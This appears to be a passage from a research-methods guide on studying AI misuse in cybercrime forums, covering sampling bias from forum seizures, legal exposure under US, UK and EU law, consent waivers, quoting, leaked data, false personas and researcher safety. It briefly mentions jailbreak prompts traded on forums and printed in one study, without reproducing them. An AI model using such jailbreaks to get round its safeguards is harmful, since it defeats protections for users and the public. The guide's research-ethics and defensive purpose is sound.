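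A count can also change because the observer changes which forums it monitors. Rapid7 says that the five forums it tracks, including XSS and BreachForums, remained central into 2026 despite the seizures, and that it expanded its monitoring to cover all five. If its total for 2025 is higher than in earlier years, part of the increase may come from the added forums.

Forum closures can distort the measured share of posts about AI as well as the number. Suppose one forum has 900 posts a month, of which 1% mention AI, and another has 100, of which 5% do. Together they have 14 AI posts in 1,000, or 1.4%. If police close the larger forum and its members move somewhere the researcher cannot see, the measured share rises to 5%, although nobody has written more about AI.

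To avoid this, researchers can base trends on sites that stayed open throughout, show each site separately, and mark every seizure and long outage on the chart. They should not combine data from a successor with data from the forum it claims to replace unless they have evidence, such as many matching accounts, that the community is the same. Even repeating a recent study may require this care. XSS and BreachForums supplied 76 of the 163 threads (47%) that Dupont and colleagues analysed, so the same search in 2026 would draw on a very different mix of forums.

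### Stating the population, with Dread as an example

A reader can use the following steps to work out whom a result describes. The example is a finding by Sundriyal and colleagues, who write in their abstract that the bridgers on Dread, a small group of users, hold an underground fraud ecosystem together and produce most of its content.

1. **Write down the sites, sections and dates.** The data come from nine communities on one English-language forum, between February 2018 and January 2026.
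2. **Find out how those sites entered the sample.** The researchers chose /d/Fraud themselves. The other eight are communities that its members often named and that survived the exclusions.
3. **List who was there but left no data.** The study cannot see lurkers or private messages, and its totals exclude deleted users. The researchers also left out communities with fewer than 100 posts.
4. **Check who wrote the material.** Most accounts (71.6%) posted in only one of the nine communities. Some people may have run several accounts, and undercover police officers or security analysts may have run others.
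5. **Compare this group with the one in the claim.** An "ecosystem" of fraud would also include markets, encrypted channels and forums in other languages, which the researchers acknowledge they did not cover. An account that posts in only one community on Dread may belong to someone who is active in several places elsewhere. The study would then make fraudsters seem more specialized than they are.
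6. **Rewrite the result with its population in the same sentence, and check the number.** The bridgers' share is 48.4%, which is just under half and not a majority.

The result then covers only accounts that posted publicly in nine fraud communities on the English-language forum Dread between February 2018 and January 2026, excluding deleted users. Among these accounts, the 8.8% that were active in at least three of six stages wrote 48.4% of the posts and comments. This finding is useful to anyone who wants to understand or disrupt those communities, but it does not show that removing the same share of fraudsters elsewhere would have a comparable effect. The same limits apply to the study's AI figures.

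## Legal exposure when collecting and keeping forum data

After choosing its sites, a research team must work out whether it can legally enter them, copy what it finds and keep the copy. There seems to be no reported case in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union on whether a university may scrape a criminal forum. Lawyers therefore reason from cases about ordinary businesses, and much of their advice is opinion.

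### Entering and copying a site in the United States

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's rules. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use that database and his motive did not matter. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether written terms, such as a forum's ban on scraping, can too.

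*hiQ v. LinkedIn* concerned a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in 2019 and again in 2022 that copying pages open to everyone probably does not violate the CFAA. Both rulings were on a preliminary injunction, and courts outside the circuit need not follow them.

hiQ still lost on contract. In late 2022 the trial court held that LinkedIn's user agreement validly banned scraping and fake accounts, and that hiQ had breached it. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) describes the settlement that followed, which included a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. According to the National Law Review's *LinkedIn’s Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment*, hiQ also accepted liability under the CFAA, partly for using fake accounts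 to reach password-protected pages. It accepted liability for two further civil wrongs as well, trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) and misappropriation, as Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ* (2022) explains. The companies agreed these terms between themselves, so they set no precedent.

The fake accounts are the part of the case closest to forum research. *A tight scrape* (Turk, Pastrana and Collier) describes scraping 26 forums, 16 of which required an account. Researchers normally register under an invented name. The US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) says the best way to avoid legal problems over access is to use credentials provided by the forum's operators. Using stolen credentials or exploiting a flaw in the site can be a crime.

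The department also warned, before *Van Buren*, that accessing a forum in violation of its policies may raise CFAA issues. Under the department's 2022 charging policy, however, prosecutors should not bring charges merely because someone broke a public website's terms, for example by using a pseudonym. The policy does not bind private litigants or state prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. It also protects good-faith security research, but defines this as testing for and correcting security flaws, which does not clearly include studying a forum.

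A researcher faces more legal risk once a forum's operator has told them to leave. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, even though users had volunteered their passwords. A forum ban is arguably a similar notice. If so, opening a second account or borrowing a member's login after a ban is riskier than using an account the operator has never objected to.

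Sending an AI agent to collect the posts would not protect the researcher either. On 4 August 2026, in a ruling that was also preliminary, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction that had stopped Perplexity's shopping assistant from using Amazon's site for customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the court's view that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, even though Perplexity's servers supplied the assistant's instructions, as the law firm ZwillGen describes. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and that word means a person. On that reasoning, a researcher who sends an agent into a forum is the person accessing it.

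### Computer misuse in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make a computer perform a function in order to access data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised when nobody entitled to control it has consented. An operator who makes pages public has presumably consented to people reading them. Consent is harder to infer when the site has a login and a rule against scraping, and a researcher who has read the rule would struggle to deny knowing about it. British courts have not clearly settled whether such a rule is enough to make access unauthorised, and the Act has no defence for research.

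The government has promised to reform the Computer Misuse Act, but the reform would probably not help forum researchers. In February 2026 an MP asked whether a planned defence would cover threat intelligence, and Security Minister Dan Jarvis answered by pointing to an ongoing review (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). In May the government announced that it would update the Act through a National Security Bill, which industry campaigners welcomed (CyberUp Campaign, *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*).

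People briefed on the plans told The Record, in *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, that the defence would apply only to scanning internet-facing systems, and only to British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people held. Accessing attackers' infrastructure to study their campaigns would remain a crime. A senior police officer had told one researcher not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest, which may be realistic but is not a legal protection.

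A similarly named Act of Parliament is already in force. The government's page for the *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) dates Royal Assent to 8 July 2026. According to the main factsheet, *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026*, it lets the Home Secretary designate bodies engaged in state threats and creates offences of supporting, assisting or materially benefiting from them. It could therefore affect a researcher who pays a hacking group with links to a foreign state, but it is not the promised research defence.

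A 2013 EU directive sets a minimum for member states' hacking laws, which can be stricter. States must criminalise intentional access to a computer system without right when the person infringes a security measure, except in minor cases. This minimum covers entering a forum with a stolen password but not reading open pages. It is much less clear whether a scraper infringes a security measure by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

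### Contracts with forums and chat companies

Someone who runs a criminal forum is unlikely to sue a university, since they would have to appear in court under their real name. Lawful companies that host criminal communities are more likely to enforce their terms. Discord, for example, forbids scraping without its written consent and can close the accounts involved or sue.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy material for text and data mining if they have lawful access to it, and a contract cannot remove that right. UK law has a similar exception for non-commercial research. Both exceptions concern copying, so neither gives a researcher permission to enter a forum.

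### Asking questions, helping and paying

The Department of Justice wrote its 2020 guidance for private security staff who gather intelligence without criminal intent. Academics can use the same reasoning, but the guidance does not have the force of law. It covers only federal criminal law, not state law, civil claims or foreign law. It also excludes forums that trade in child abuse images, where intentional access can itself be a crime.

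According to the department, someone who only reads and collects openly posted messages faces "practically no risk of federal criminal liability". Using an invented persona does not change this, as long as the person gains access in an authorised way and is not committing fraud. Impersonating a real person or claiming to be a government official can cause legal trouble.

Asking forum members general questions adds only a little legal risk, but the risk increases substantially if a post appears to solicit a crime. Asking which chatbots members find useful would probably be a general question, while asking someone to build a phishing kit would look like solicitation. Even an innocent question can draw a researcher into an investigation, because police watching the forum may be unable to tell researchers from customers.

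Helping other members carries far more legal risk. A person who knowingly gives technical advice that helps someone breach a network may be guilty of aiding and abetting. Agreeing that a crime should happen can be conspiracy, and under the CFAA the agreement alone is enough. By the same reasoning, a researcher should not repair a member's jailbreak or post a working one to gain trust. In the UK, the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it, though acting reasonably is a defence.

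A forum's entry requirements can force researchers to choose between paying and demonstrating hacking experience before any research begins. Turk and colleagues mention a closed Russian forum that charged $100 for an account but gave free ones to applicants who demonstrated extensive hacking experience. The Department of Justice advises against supplying any valid, useful information that could facilitate a crime, even to prove oneself to a forum. Paying the fee avoids that problem but sends money to the forum's operators.

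Payment is not automatically illegal. The department says that merely buying malware or details of a security flaw, without criminal intent, is generally lawful in the United States. It gives two exceptions:

- **The product.** Possessing software designed mainly to intercept communications secretly may be a crime.
- **The seller.** US law restricts transactions with designated terrorist groups and with people or organisations under sanctions. A criminal sanctions case requires proof of wilfulness, but the US Treasury can impose a civil penalty on a buyer who did not know who the seller was. Britain's sanctions authority has had a similar power since 2022.

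Buying stolen data is harder to justify. Federal prosecutors have not typically charged victims who tried to buy back their own data. A person who knowingly buys someone else's data without permission may be investigated, and the purchase can be a crime if the data includes trade secrets. The Justice Department advises buyers who unexpectedly receive other people's data to set it aside, stop reading it, and contact the police or the owner, so a researcher who follows this advice cannot analyse the data.

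The department recommends that organisations agree written rules with their lawyers in advance and record what staff do on a forum and why. These records can help show a legitimate purpose, but they do not make an unlawful act lawful.

### Personal data about offences

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, and the UK has its own version. A username can be personal data, especially if its owner uses it on several sites. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a holder who could not reasonably identify the person. But a team with millions of posts, some containing email addresses or real names, cannot safely assume that it holds no personal data.

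Legal protections still apply to data that anyone can read. Hughes and colleagues point out that public posts may include personal details of someone a member has doxxed, meaning exposed online without consent. Researchers therefore cannot treat everything on a forum as information that people chose to make public about themselves.

A team first needs a lawful basis for using personal data, which does not have to be consent. A public university can often rely on a task in the public interest, and a private institute on its legitimate interests if these outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

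Article 10 adds that anyone other than an official authority may use data about criminal convictions and offences only where EU or national law allows it and provides safeguards. UK law expressly includes alleged offences and has a condition for research in the public interest. EU countries have their own rules, so a project that is lawful in one may not be authorised in another. It is unsettled whether an unproven boast by a pseudonymous forum member counts as criminal-offence data throughout the EU, so the cautious course is to assume that it does.

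The GDPR lets researchers reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it longer than would otherwise be lawful. It also lets national law limit people's rights to see their data, correct it or object to its use for research. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, such as collecting no more data than necessary and replacing names with codes where the research allows it. A team that handles criminal-offence data on a large scale must also assess the risks to people before it starts.

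Researchers who hold people's data normally have to tell them so. Article 14 of the GDPR excuses researchers if this is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the research. A team that has scraped tens of thousands of pseudonymous accounts has a good case for this exemption, since it has no reliable way to reach the owners and might be banned for posting a message on the forum. The team must still protect those people's interests, including by publishing the information it would have sent them, for example on the project's website.

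Turk and colleagues write that their collections generally comply with laws such as the GDPR because collecting the data is clearly in the public interest. This is their own opinion, and public interest is only part of the test. A project also needs authority under Article 10, safeguards and a public notice. The rules may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data and the provisions on research. American universities have no equivalent federal law, but the GDPR can apply to organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it.

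### When police or courts demand the data

Researchers who promise confidentiality may be unable to keep that promise. Between 2001 and 2006, researchers on Boston College's Belfast Project interviewed former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland and told them the recordings would stay secret until they died. The university's contract with the project's director promised confidentiality only as far as American law allowed, but the form the interviewees signed left out that limit.

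In 2011 police in Northern Ireland were investigating the 1972 abduction and murder of Jean McConville. The UK requested Boston College's interview tapes under a treaty that commits it and the US to help with each other's criminal investigations, and US prosecutors issued subpoenas. Two of the researchers went to court to block them. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the treaty gave the researchers no right to object and that the constitutional protection of free speech did not let them withhold the material. Boston College had more success with a narrower argument about relevance, and in 2013 the same court cut the number of interviews to be handed over from 85 to 11.

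In 2019 a Belfast judge ruled the tapes inadmissible in the case of Ivor Bell, a former republican accused of involvement in the murder, and Bell was cleared. By then the police had already obtained interviews that the participants had expected to stay secret.

Researchers have promised nothing to the people whose forum posts they scrape, and police can often copy the same pages themselves. Material that only the research team has is more sensitive, such as interview notes, posts since deleted from the forum, and any file linking a username to a real name. A team cannot be forced to produce a file that it never made or had already deleted under a routine schedule, but deleting material after a legal demand arrives can be an offence. Courts can also penalise the loss of evidence in an ordinary civil dispute, as when hiQ was sanctioned for failing to preserve it.

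Some American projects have stronger protection. The National Institutes of Health and some other federal agencies issue Certificates of Confidentiality, which let researchers refuse most demands for identifiable, sensitive information about participants. A separate law protects identifiable data collected in research funded by certain Justice Department agencies. A computer science project with other funding does not automatically get either protection, and it is uncertain how far a certificate would cover public posts by people who never agreed to take part.

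The UK has no equivalent certificate, and a judge can order a university to hand over even confidential material. The law varies across EU countries. In Germany, authorities seized a university's interviews with prisoners about Islamist radicalisation. The Constitutional Court dismissed the researcher's complaint as inadmissible in 2023, but expressed serious doubts about the decision to allow the seizure, because academic freedom includes collecting data in confidence.

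### Four ways to study the same Dark AI product

Suppose a British university and an American partner want to study a Dark AI chatbot. They could read about it on an open forum, scrape a forum that requires registration, buy a subscription, or download a leaked copy of a forum's database.

| Activity | Reasonably settled | Unsettled or a matter of opinion | Useful precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an open forum | Reading alone carries almost no US federal criminal risk; notes about identifiable people are personal data | Whether a pseudonymous boast is criminal-offence data across the EU | Leave usernames out of the notes |
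| Scraping a registered forum | Entering with a stolen login is a crime; the GDPR covers personal data in the copy | Whether breaking a no-scraping rule makes access unauthorised | Use an account the forum issued, and take legal advice after a ban |
| Buying a subscription | Sanctions penalties can apply even if the buyer does not know who the seller is | How 2020 advice on buying malware applies to a chatbot | Get written approval and check the seller's names and payment addresses against sanctions lists |
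| Using a leaked database | The fact that it leaked does not end data protection duties | Whether the value of the research justifies holding private messages | Ask whether public posts could answer the question |

Scraping a forum creates two problems that reading it does not. The team needs an account, which makes it subject to the forum's rules, and it ends up with a permanent copy of data about thousands of people. Licensing the CrimeBB dataset avoids the first problem, but the team still has data protection duties and must follow the licence.

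The chatbot subscription involves much less personal data, and the main risks come from the payment and from what the team does with the chatbot. Each renewal pays a seller whose identity the team probably cannot verify. In the UK it is an offence to obtain a hacking tool intending to use it for a computer crime, or to supply one believing that it is likely to be used for one. A team that tests the chatbot on its own isolated machines should be able to show that it had no such intention. Publishing working malware that the chatbot wrote would be much harder to defend. The team should also keep real people's details out of its prompts, because the seller may be able to read them.

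The leaked database carries the most data protection risk. Hughes and colleagues found that 18.8% of the articles they reviewed used leaked data, which can include private messages, email addresses and IP addresses. In the UK, knowingly or recklessly obtaining or keeping personal data without the consent of whoever controlled it can be an offence. People who act with a view to academic publication have a defence if they reasonably believe that the public interest justifies obtaining or keeping the data. The British team would have to make that case for this particular database, and the case would be weak if the team only wanted to know the chatbot's price, which the seller's public advertisement probably gives.

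## Consent, privacy and the conduct of researchers

A study can be lawful and still harm the people it describes. Ethics boards usually guard against this by asking researchers to get informed consent, which means explaining the study and letting each person decide whether to take part. Researchers who scrape forums seldom ask for consent, so they need other ways to protect forum members, the victims whose details appear in posts, and themselves.

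### Why forum studies do not ask for consent

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapted the ethical principles of American medical and behavioural research to computing. It divides consent into notice, comprehension and voluntariness, so researchers must describe the study's benefits and risks, use language a 14-year-old could follow, and let people refuse or withdraw without penalty. Consent to one study does not cover another, and one member of a group cannot consent for the rest. Under the British Society of Criminology's *Statement of Ethics*, researchers should also explain who is funding the work and how they will publish it.

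A forum study can meet few of these requirements. Dupont and colleagues analysed threads with 1,661 contributors, and a team using the whole of CrimeBB would have to contact everyone who wrote its more than 129 million posts. Even a small study could do harm by asking for consent. The British Sociological Association warns in *Ethics Guidelines and Collated Resources for Digital Research* that a request to take part may itself be intrusive. A reply also creates a record linking the member's account to a research project, and the police could later demand that record.

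Conway (2021), in *Online Extremism and Terrorism Research Ethics*, writes that a duty to inform people they are being studied could bias the study. On a criminal forum, members might stop posting or ban the researcher, and those who agreed would probably differ from those who refused. Conway describes a compromise in which researchers ask the forum's administrator for consent instead. This is quicker, but a criminal forum's administrator has good reason to refuse and no authority to consent for the members.

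### Conditions for a waiver

The British Society of Criminology expects researchers to obtain free and informed consent "in all but exceptional circumstances". A case is exceptional because the topic is important, not because people are difficult to reach. The Society accepts covert research where the ends might justify the means, and gives studies of the National Front, a British far-right party, as an example. It also accepts that researchers cannot seek consent from each person in a crowd or riot.

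Its advice on internet research is more cautious. Posts that people deliberately made public may be in the public domain, but researchers should question this each time, protect people's identities, and obtain consent where the research might prejudice their legitimate rights.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas cite the Society for a broader rule that researchers may waive consent when studying publicly accessible online communities, particularly if they focus on collective behaviour. The 2015 statement contains no such rule. They seem to have combined its passages on crowds and on public posts, which is reasonable, but they leave out the condition about people's rights. The Society also calls its statement aspirational, so a team can cite it to support a request for a waiver but still needs an ethics board to grant one.

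Dittrich and colleagues set out four conditions, which they take from US federal rules:

1. The research poses no more than minimal risk to the people studied.
2. Going without consent does not harm their rights or welfare.
3. The team could not practicably do the research if it had to obtain consent.
4. Where appropriate, researchers tell people about the study afterwards.

All four conditions must hold, so the difficulty of getting consent does not justify a waiver on its own. A forum study easily meets the third condition, and Dittrich and colleagues expect that people who study crime will often ask to skip the fourth as well. Whether a study meets the first two depends largely on what the team does with the posts after copying them. Counting the threads that mention ChatGPT exposes nobody, but profiling one seller could lead to an arrest.

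A later revision of the federal rules added a fifth condition, which requires researchers who use identifiable private information to show that they could not practicably do the study without it in identifiable form. Researchers studying a forum can often replace usernames with codes before analysis, and then they have no reason to keep the original usernames with the text.

Dittrich and colleagues also warn that a board may refuse to treat openly accessible data as public if it contains details that identify people. They expect more difficulty with data not yet collected than with existing records. A study of the CrimeBB archive may therefore be approved more easily than a plan to scrape the same forum next month, although members face much the same risk from both.

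### Whether public posts need consent at all

Some researchers think these conditions are unnecessary for public posts. Gundur, Berry and Taodang argue in *Using Digital Open Source and Crowdsourced Data in Studies of Deviance* that anyone who posts in an ungated space should know that others, including the state, can read the post. They think hurdles to using such posts hinder knowledge. Supporters of this view often compare a public post to a letter in a newspaper, which a researcher can quote without asking the writer.

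The argument covers fewer forums than it appears to. Gundur and colleagues also write that researchers cannot ethically scrape sites whose terms forbid it, and many forums have such a rule or require an account. A ban may deserve little moral weight when the forum's operator profits from stolen data, but members may have relied on it too.

Members may also have expected more privacy than the argument implies. Someone who writes for others in a thread has not necessarily agreed to a permanent, searchable archive. Conway points out that researchers may not know what members expect, and that members' expectations differ, so it is unclear whether to follow those of the most open members or the most private.

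One answer is to look at the community's own norms. Conway cites researchers who concluded from the libertarian principles on illegal drug markets that users regarded their posts as free to use. That conclusion is convenient for researchers, but some members' politics are weak evidence of what the rest expect. *Ethical Approaches to Studying Cybercrime*, by Pickering, Roth and Webber, reports from earlier studies that forum members write for strangers, under pseudonyms, and know that outsiders may be watching. This argument is more persuasive and justifies reading open boards, but it is weaker for vetted sections and does not extend to private messages.

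Minors present a harder problem because even a careful researcher cannot identify them. UKRI's *Internet mediated research*, guidance from the UK's main public research funder, warns that children may not understand the implications of what they post. Conway gives the example of Feuerkrieg Division, a largely online far-right group allegedly founded by a 13-year-old boy in Estonia.

To check members' ages, researchers would have to collect proof of identity, which would put everyone at greater risk. A practical alternative is to treat every member as a possible minor and publish nothing that identifies anyone. Some researchers already follow this rule for everyone except known public figures. It reduces the harm, but any children in the community still have not consented. An ethics board should explicitly decide whether that is acceptable instead of assuming that all members are adults.

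Hughes, Collier and Thomas acknowledge that community members could face legal consequences if someone identified them, and that even an apparent association with crime could hurt them. The reply is that police can already read the public posts, so a study that only counts and summarises them adds little risk.

This reply fails once researchers create evidence that the police do not have, for example by matching one person's accounts across several forums or connecting a username to a real name. Hughes, Collier and Thomas did not try to identify anyone. A study that does try needs a separate justification and should not rely on a waiver that a board granted for counting threads.

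### Two ways to quote a forum

Ethics boards approved both of the 2026 studies compared here, yet the researchers made almost opposite choices about quotation.

| | Hughes, Collier and Thomas | Dupont and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forums | None named | All 21 named |
| Wording of quotations | Altered | Printed, with some web addresses removed |
| Usernames | Labels such as "Forum user A" | Invented names that resemble the originals |
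| Date given | Quarter and year | Exact day |
| What this protects | The member and the forum | The member's username |
| What it costs | Readers cannot check a quotation against the original | Readers may be able to find the member |

Altering the wording of a quotation protects forum members because readers can search for the exact words. Sheffield Hallam University's *Research ethics guidelines for internet mediated research* warn that a reader can use a search engine to trace a published quotation to the original forum archive. The original post then shows the username. Where Dupont and colleagues translated a post, a search for the English words may fail, but the forum and date still narrow the search to one day's posts. Their invented names therefore offer little protection against a determined reader who can get into the forum.

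In return, their readers with access to the forum can open the thread and see whether the writer was joking, whether the translation is fair and what other members replied. Readers of Hughes, Collier and Thomas cannot do this. Other academics can license CrimeBB and repeat the search using the words and dates given in the paper, but they would struggle to match an altered quotation to its source or judge how much the wording had changed. Readers also cannot tell whether several quotations come from one forum, which matters when a paper makes a claim about cybercrime communities in general.

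Hughes, Collier and Thomas also wanted to protect the forums. They reason that publicity could bring pressure from regulators and police, and that takedowns would affect members who had done nothing illegal. This is a weaker reason for withholding the forums' names. The British Society of Criminology does not expect researchers to shield from harm institutions that are responsible for the damage under study, and a forum that profits from stolen data is arguably one. Withholding the names also prevents readers from judging the sampling frame.

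Altering a quotation works best for hiding its source from casual readers and search engines. Anyone with a copy of the forum could probably use a program that compares texts by meaning to find the post closest to the altered version.

A team could combine the two approaches by listing its forums once, as Dupont and colleagues did, then paraphrasing each quotation and dating it only by quarter. It could also keep a private list of the original threads so that an editor or another licensed researcher could check the quotations. Readers would see the sampling frame, but few could trace a quotation to a person.

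Quotations can also pass on criminal methods. Dupont and colleagues printed one forum member's jailbreak prompt and another's instructions for getting an AI subscription with a false student card. Publishing them in the paper brought them to new readers, although anyone on the forum could already read them and jailbreak prompts may soon stop working. Describing the technique instead of quoting it would have supported the same finding.

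### Leaked data and victims' details

Hackers sometimes publish a forum's whole database, including the private messages. In *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (2017), Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues examined more than 20 peer-reviewed papers that used illicitly obtained data and found that they dealt with ethical issues inconsistently, and sometimes not at all. A common defence is that the researchers had no part in the hack and that anyone can download the data. Ienca and Vayena argue in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021) that this may make the research lawful, but that research integrity requires more.

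Ienca and Vayena proposed six considerations: the balance of risk and benefit, whether the data is unique, consent, whether researchers can trace the data's source, privacy, and approval by an ethics board. In *Ethical Conundrums*, Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025) describe how they used this list to win approval at an Australian university to study hacked data from Iron March, a neo-fascist discussion board, and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They wanted to look for online signs that a person was moving towards violence.

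The uniqueness of the data was central to Waldek and colleagues' case. Iron March closed in 2017, and its members had written with little fear of being watched, so no later site offered the same material. The Gab data included private posts, which let them compare private and public writing. They also argued that Gab now blocks scraping, which made the hacked copy harder to replace.

The last two arguments are uncomfortable because people have the strongest claim to privacy over private posts, and a ban on scraping would normally count against copying a site. Another team, Poor and Davidson, decided against using hacked data from the funding site Patreon because they could obtain similar data elsewhere, writing that "we want this data but we don't need it". In research on AI misuse, the same test of need would rule out most uses of a leaked forum database, because public threads and listings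 already show what members say about chatbots and what sellers charge, though a study of private complaints from Dark AI customers might pass.

Boustead and Herr, in *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, also argue that researchers should examine how the data first became public. A file leaked by a whistleblower to expose wrongdoing raises different questions from a file of customers' messages published by a thief out of spite, even if both are equally easy to download.

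Leaks can also hurt people long after the hack. In 2015, hackers released the records of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. Some users then lost relationships, some went to prison in countries that ban homosexuality, and some killed themselves. A researcher who links such data to another dataset can expose people again.

Ordinary scraped posts pose a similar danger to victims whose card numbers, passwords or home addresses appear in them. Ethics boards can overlook these people because victims are not the research subjects. Dittrich and colleagues therefore want researchers to consider everyone a study could harm.

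A team studying AI misuse seldom needs the card numbers, email addresses and phone numbers that appear in posts. It can search for these as the posts arrive and replace them with labels before anyone reads the text. Researchers can still tell from the labels that a thread offered stolen data. If the team finds newly stolen data, it may be unable to warn thousands of victims, but it could tell the bank or service provider that can block the cards or reset the passwords. Dittrich and colleagues recommend keeping a list of contacts for this purpose.

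### False personas and payments

Most people on forums use invented names, so a researcher who registers under one deceives members only slightly. Conway finds such concealment easier to defend than active deception, and notes that ethics boards often approve it only if the researcher reads without taking part. For example, the researcher who ran the account for the XIN dataset never posted.

Entry tests can require researchers to tell a more serious lie. Some Russian-language hacking forums ask questions meant to show that an applicant is Russian. Conway also describes a neo-Nazi forum that asked applicants for a photograph of their hand to prove they were white. Researchers may have to maintain the deception after joining. Pickering and colleagues warn that deception must never amount to entrapment. If a researcher asks a seller to add a phishing feature to a chatbot, the resulting advertisement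 is no longer evidence of what criminals wanted, because the researcher requested the feature.

Personas can also distort other researchers' data. Conway observes that fake accounts make a small community look larger than it is. Dupont and colleagues report that analysts from threat intelligence firms join forums under false identities and post regularly to keep members' trust, so some of the posts in their dataset may come from analysts. A university that buys a company's data may benefit from deception that its own ethics board would have refused to approve, so the board should ask how the company gained access to the forums.

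Researchers can sometimes be open with the communities they study. Conway cites Barratt and Maddox, who told members of hidden online communities who they were and what they wanted, so that members could choose to take part and explain what their posts meant. This approach would suit a study of why offenders trust or distrust chatbots, but it would work less well for observing behaviour that members might change if they knew about the research.

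Paying sellers can help fund further crime, even when the purchase is lawful. A $30 subscription matters less than a large order, but monthly renewals reward the seller for staying in business, and each new customer makes the product look more successful. Before buying, a team should ask whether police, a company or another university already has a copy it could test.

Many of the services that Lin and colleagues examined shared an underlying system, so a research team may not need to buy every product. Once the team knows that two products use the same system, buying the second adds little to a test of what the technology can do. The team should not review a product or recommend it to other community members, even if a seller offers a discount for doing so.

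### When to report a crime

Forum researchers read about crimes every day. The British Society of Criminology says that people in the UK, including researchers, generally have no legal duty to report a crime they hear about. Terrorism is an exception. Money laundering may be another, because the Society thinks rules written mainly for regulated businesses could also cover researchers, and it recommends getting legal advice. The Society says researchers have no general legal obligation to act on child abuse or neglect, but it describes a long-standing convention that they should. Conway writes that in many EU countries it is an offence not to report certain planned crimes.

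A team therefore needs a rule for deciding what to report when the law leaves the choice open. Reporting every advertisement for stolen data would overwhelm the researchers and probably the police. Waldek and colleagues agreed to report specific illegal activity connected with a possible threat to public safety. A forum study could use a similar threshold and report, for instance, a credible plan to attack a named hospital next week. A post from 2023 about an attack that has already happened would rarely meet that threshold.

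Privacy measures can make it harder to report threats to police. If a team replaces all usernames and destroys the originals, it can report a threat but not which account made it. Keeping a protected list of the original usernames solves that problem, but a court may later demand the list, as happened with Boston College's interview tapes. A team reading live posts has a better reason to keep such a list than one working with an old archive.

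### Distress and retaliation

Ethics review grew out of medical research, where the people most at risk were the patients. Conway argues that review boards still pay too little attention to harm to researchers. Forum members may publish a researcher's home address, organise a flood of abuse, or make a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to their door. They can do this even if the researcher never posted on the forum, because the researcher's name is on the published paper.

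Most of the accounts Conway discusses come from studies of extremism, where researchers watch violent propaganda for months. A thread about coding assistants is unlikely to cause similar distress, but a researcher looking for AI misuse may also come across extortion, racist abuse or sexual images. Some members of hacking forums also have the skills to break into a researcher's online accounts. Hughes, Collier and Thomas rated the risk of retaliation as low but not absent.

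The amount of reading can also strain researchers. One of the coders in their study read more than 20,000 discussions beyond the main sample of 3,203 threads. The team had access to mental health resources or debriefing sessions. Waldek and colleagues went further, with mental health assessments and limits on viewing time. Such limits help because people do not always notice that they are struggling.

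Conway warns that the risk also depends on who the researcher is. Staying detached, as researchers are often advised to do, is much harder for someone reading hatred of a group they belong to. Junior researchers on short contracts may also find it harder to refuse the work or survive a campaign to discredit them.

Universities can do much of this preparation before a project starts. Pickering and colleagues say researchers should visit the dark web on computers separate from the university's network. The Association of Internet Researchers (2025) published a guide to researcher safety that draws on more than 30 contributors. CREST (2026), a British centre for research on security threats, advises people to report harassment to their institution and the police without waiting for it to become severe. Early reports can help police identify someone who is harassing several researchers.

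### Sharing posts and processing them with AI

Publishing a whole dataset would make a study easy to check but expose everyone in it. In 2016 two Danish students published data they had scraped from OkCupid, a dating site, including usernames, ages, locations and sexual preferences. They told critics that the information was already public. Waldek and colleagues, who recount the case, object that the students confused having access to information with being free to publish it.

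Licensed sharing, as with CrimeBB, is a compromise that lets another team test a result without making the posts publicly downloadable. Hughes, Collier and Thomas kept their copy on an encrypted server that only project members could use. But journalists and independent researchers cannot check the work, and everyone depends on each licensee to follow the rules.

Researchers also have to decide how long to keep the data. Dittrich and colleagues recommend protecting risky records fully, then destroying them once others have had enough time to check the results. This conflicts with the purpose of an archive such as CrimeBB, which is valuable because it keeps old posts. One solution is for the archive to hold the long-term record under strict controls while each project deletes its own copy when it ends.

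AI tools create another way for data to leave a team's control. Hughes, Collier and Thomas used a language model to sort 97,895 threads, and ran it on their own equipment to keep the posts under their control. Sending the threads to a cloud service would have given a company a copy of posts that might contain victims' details, and could have conflicted with Cambridge's terms for sharing the data. The sorting took four days. Running a model locally also limits a team to models it can download and run on its own machines, which may be less capable than the best commercial ones.

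Some people object to any use of these models in research because of the technology's ethical problems. Hughes, Collier and Thomas answer that researchers who write about AI adoption need to understand the tools, and say they took steps to limit the harm.

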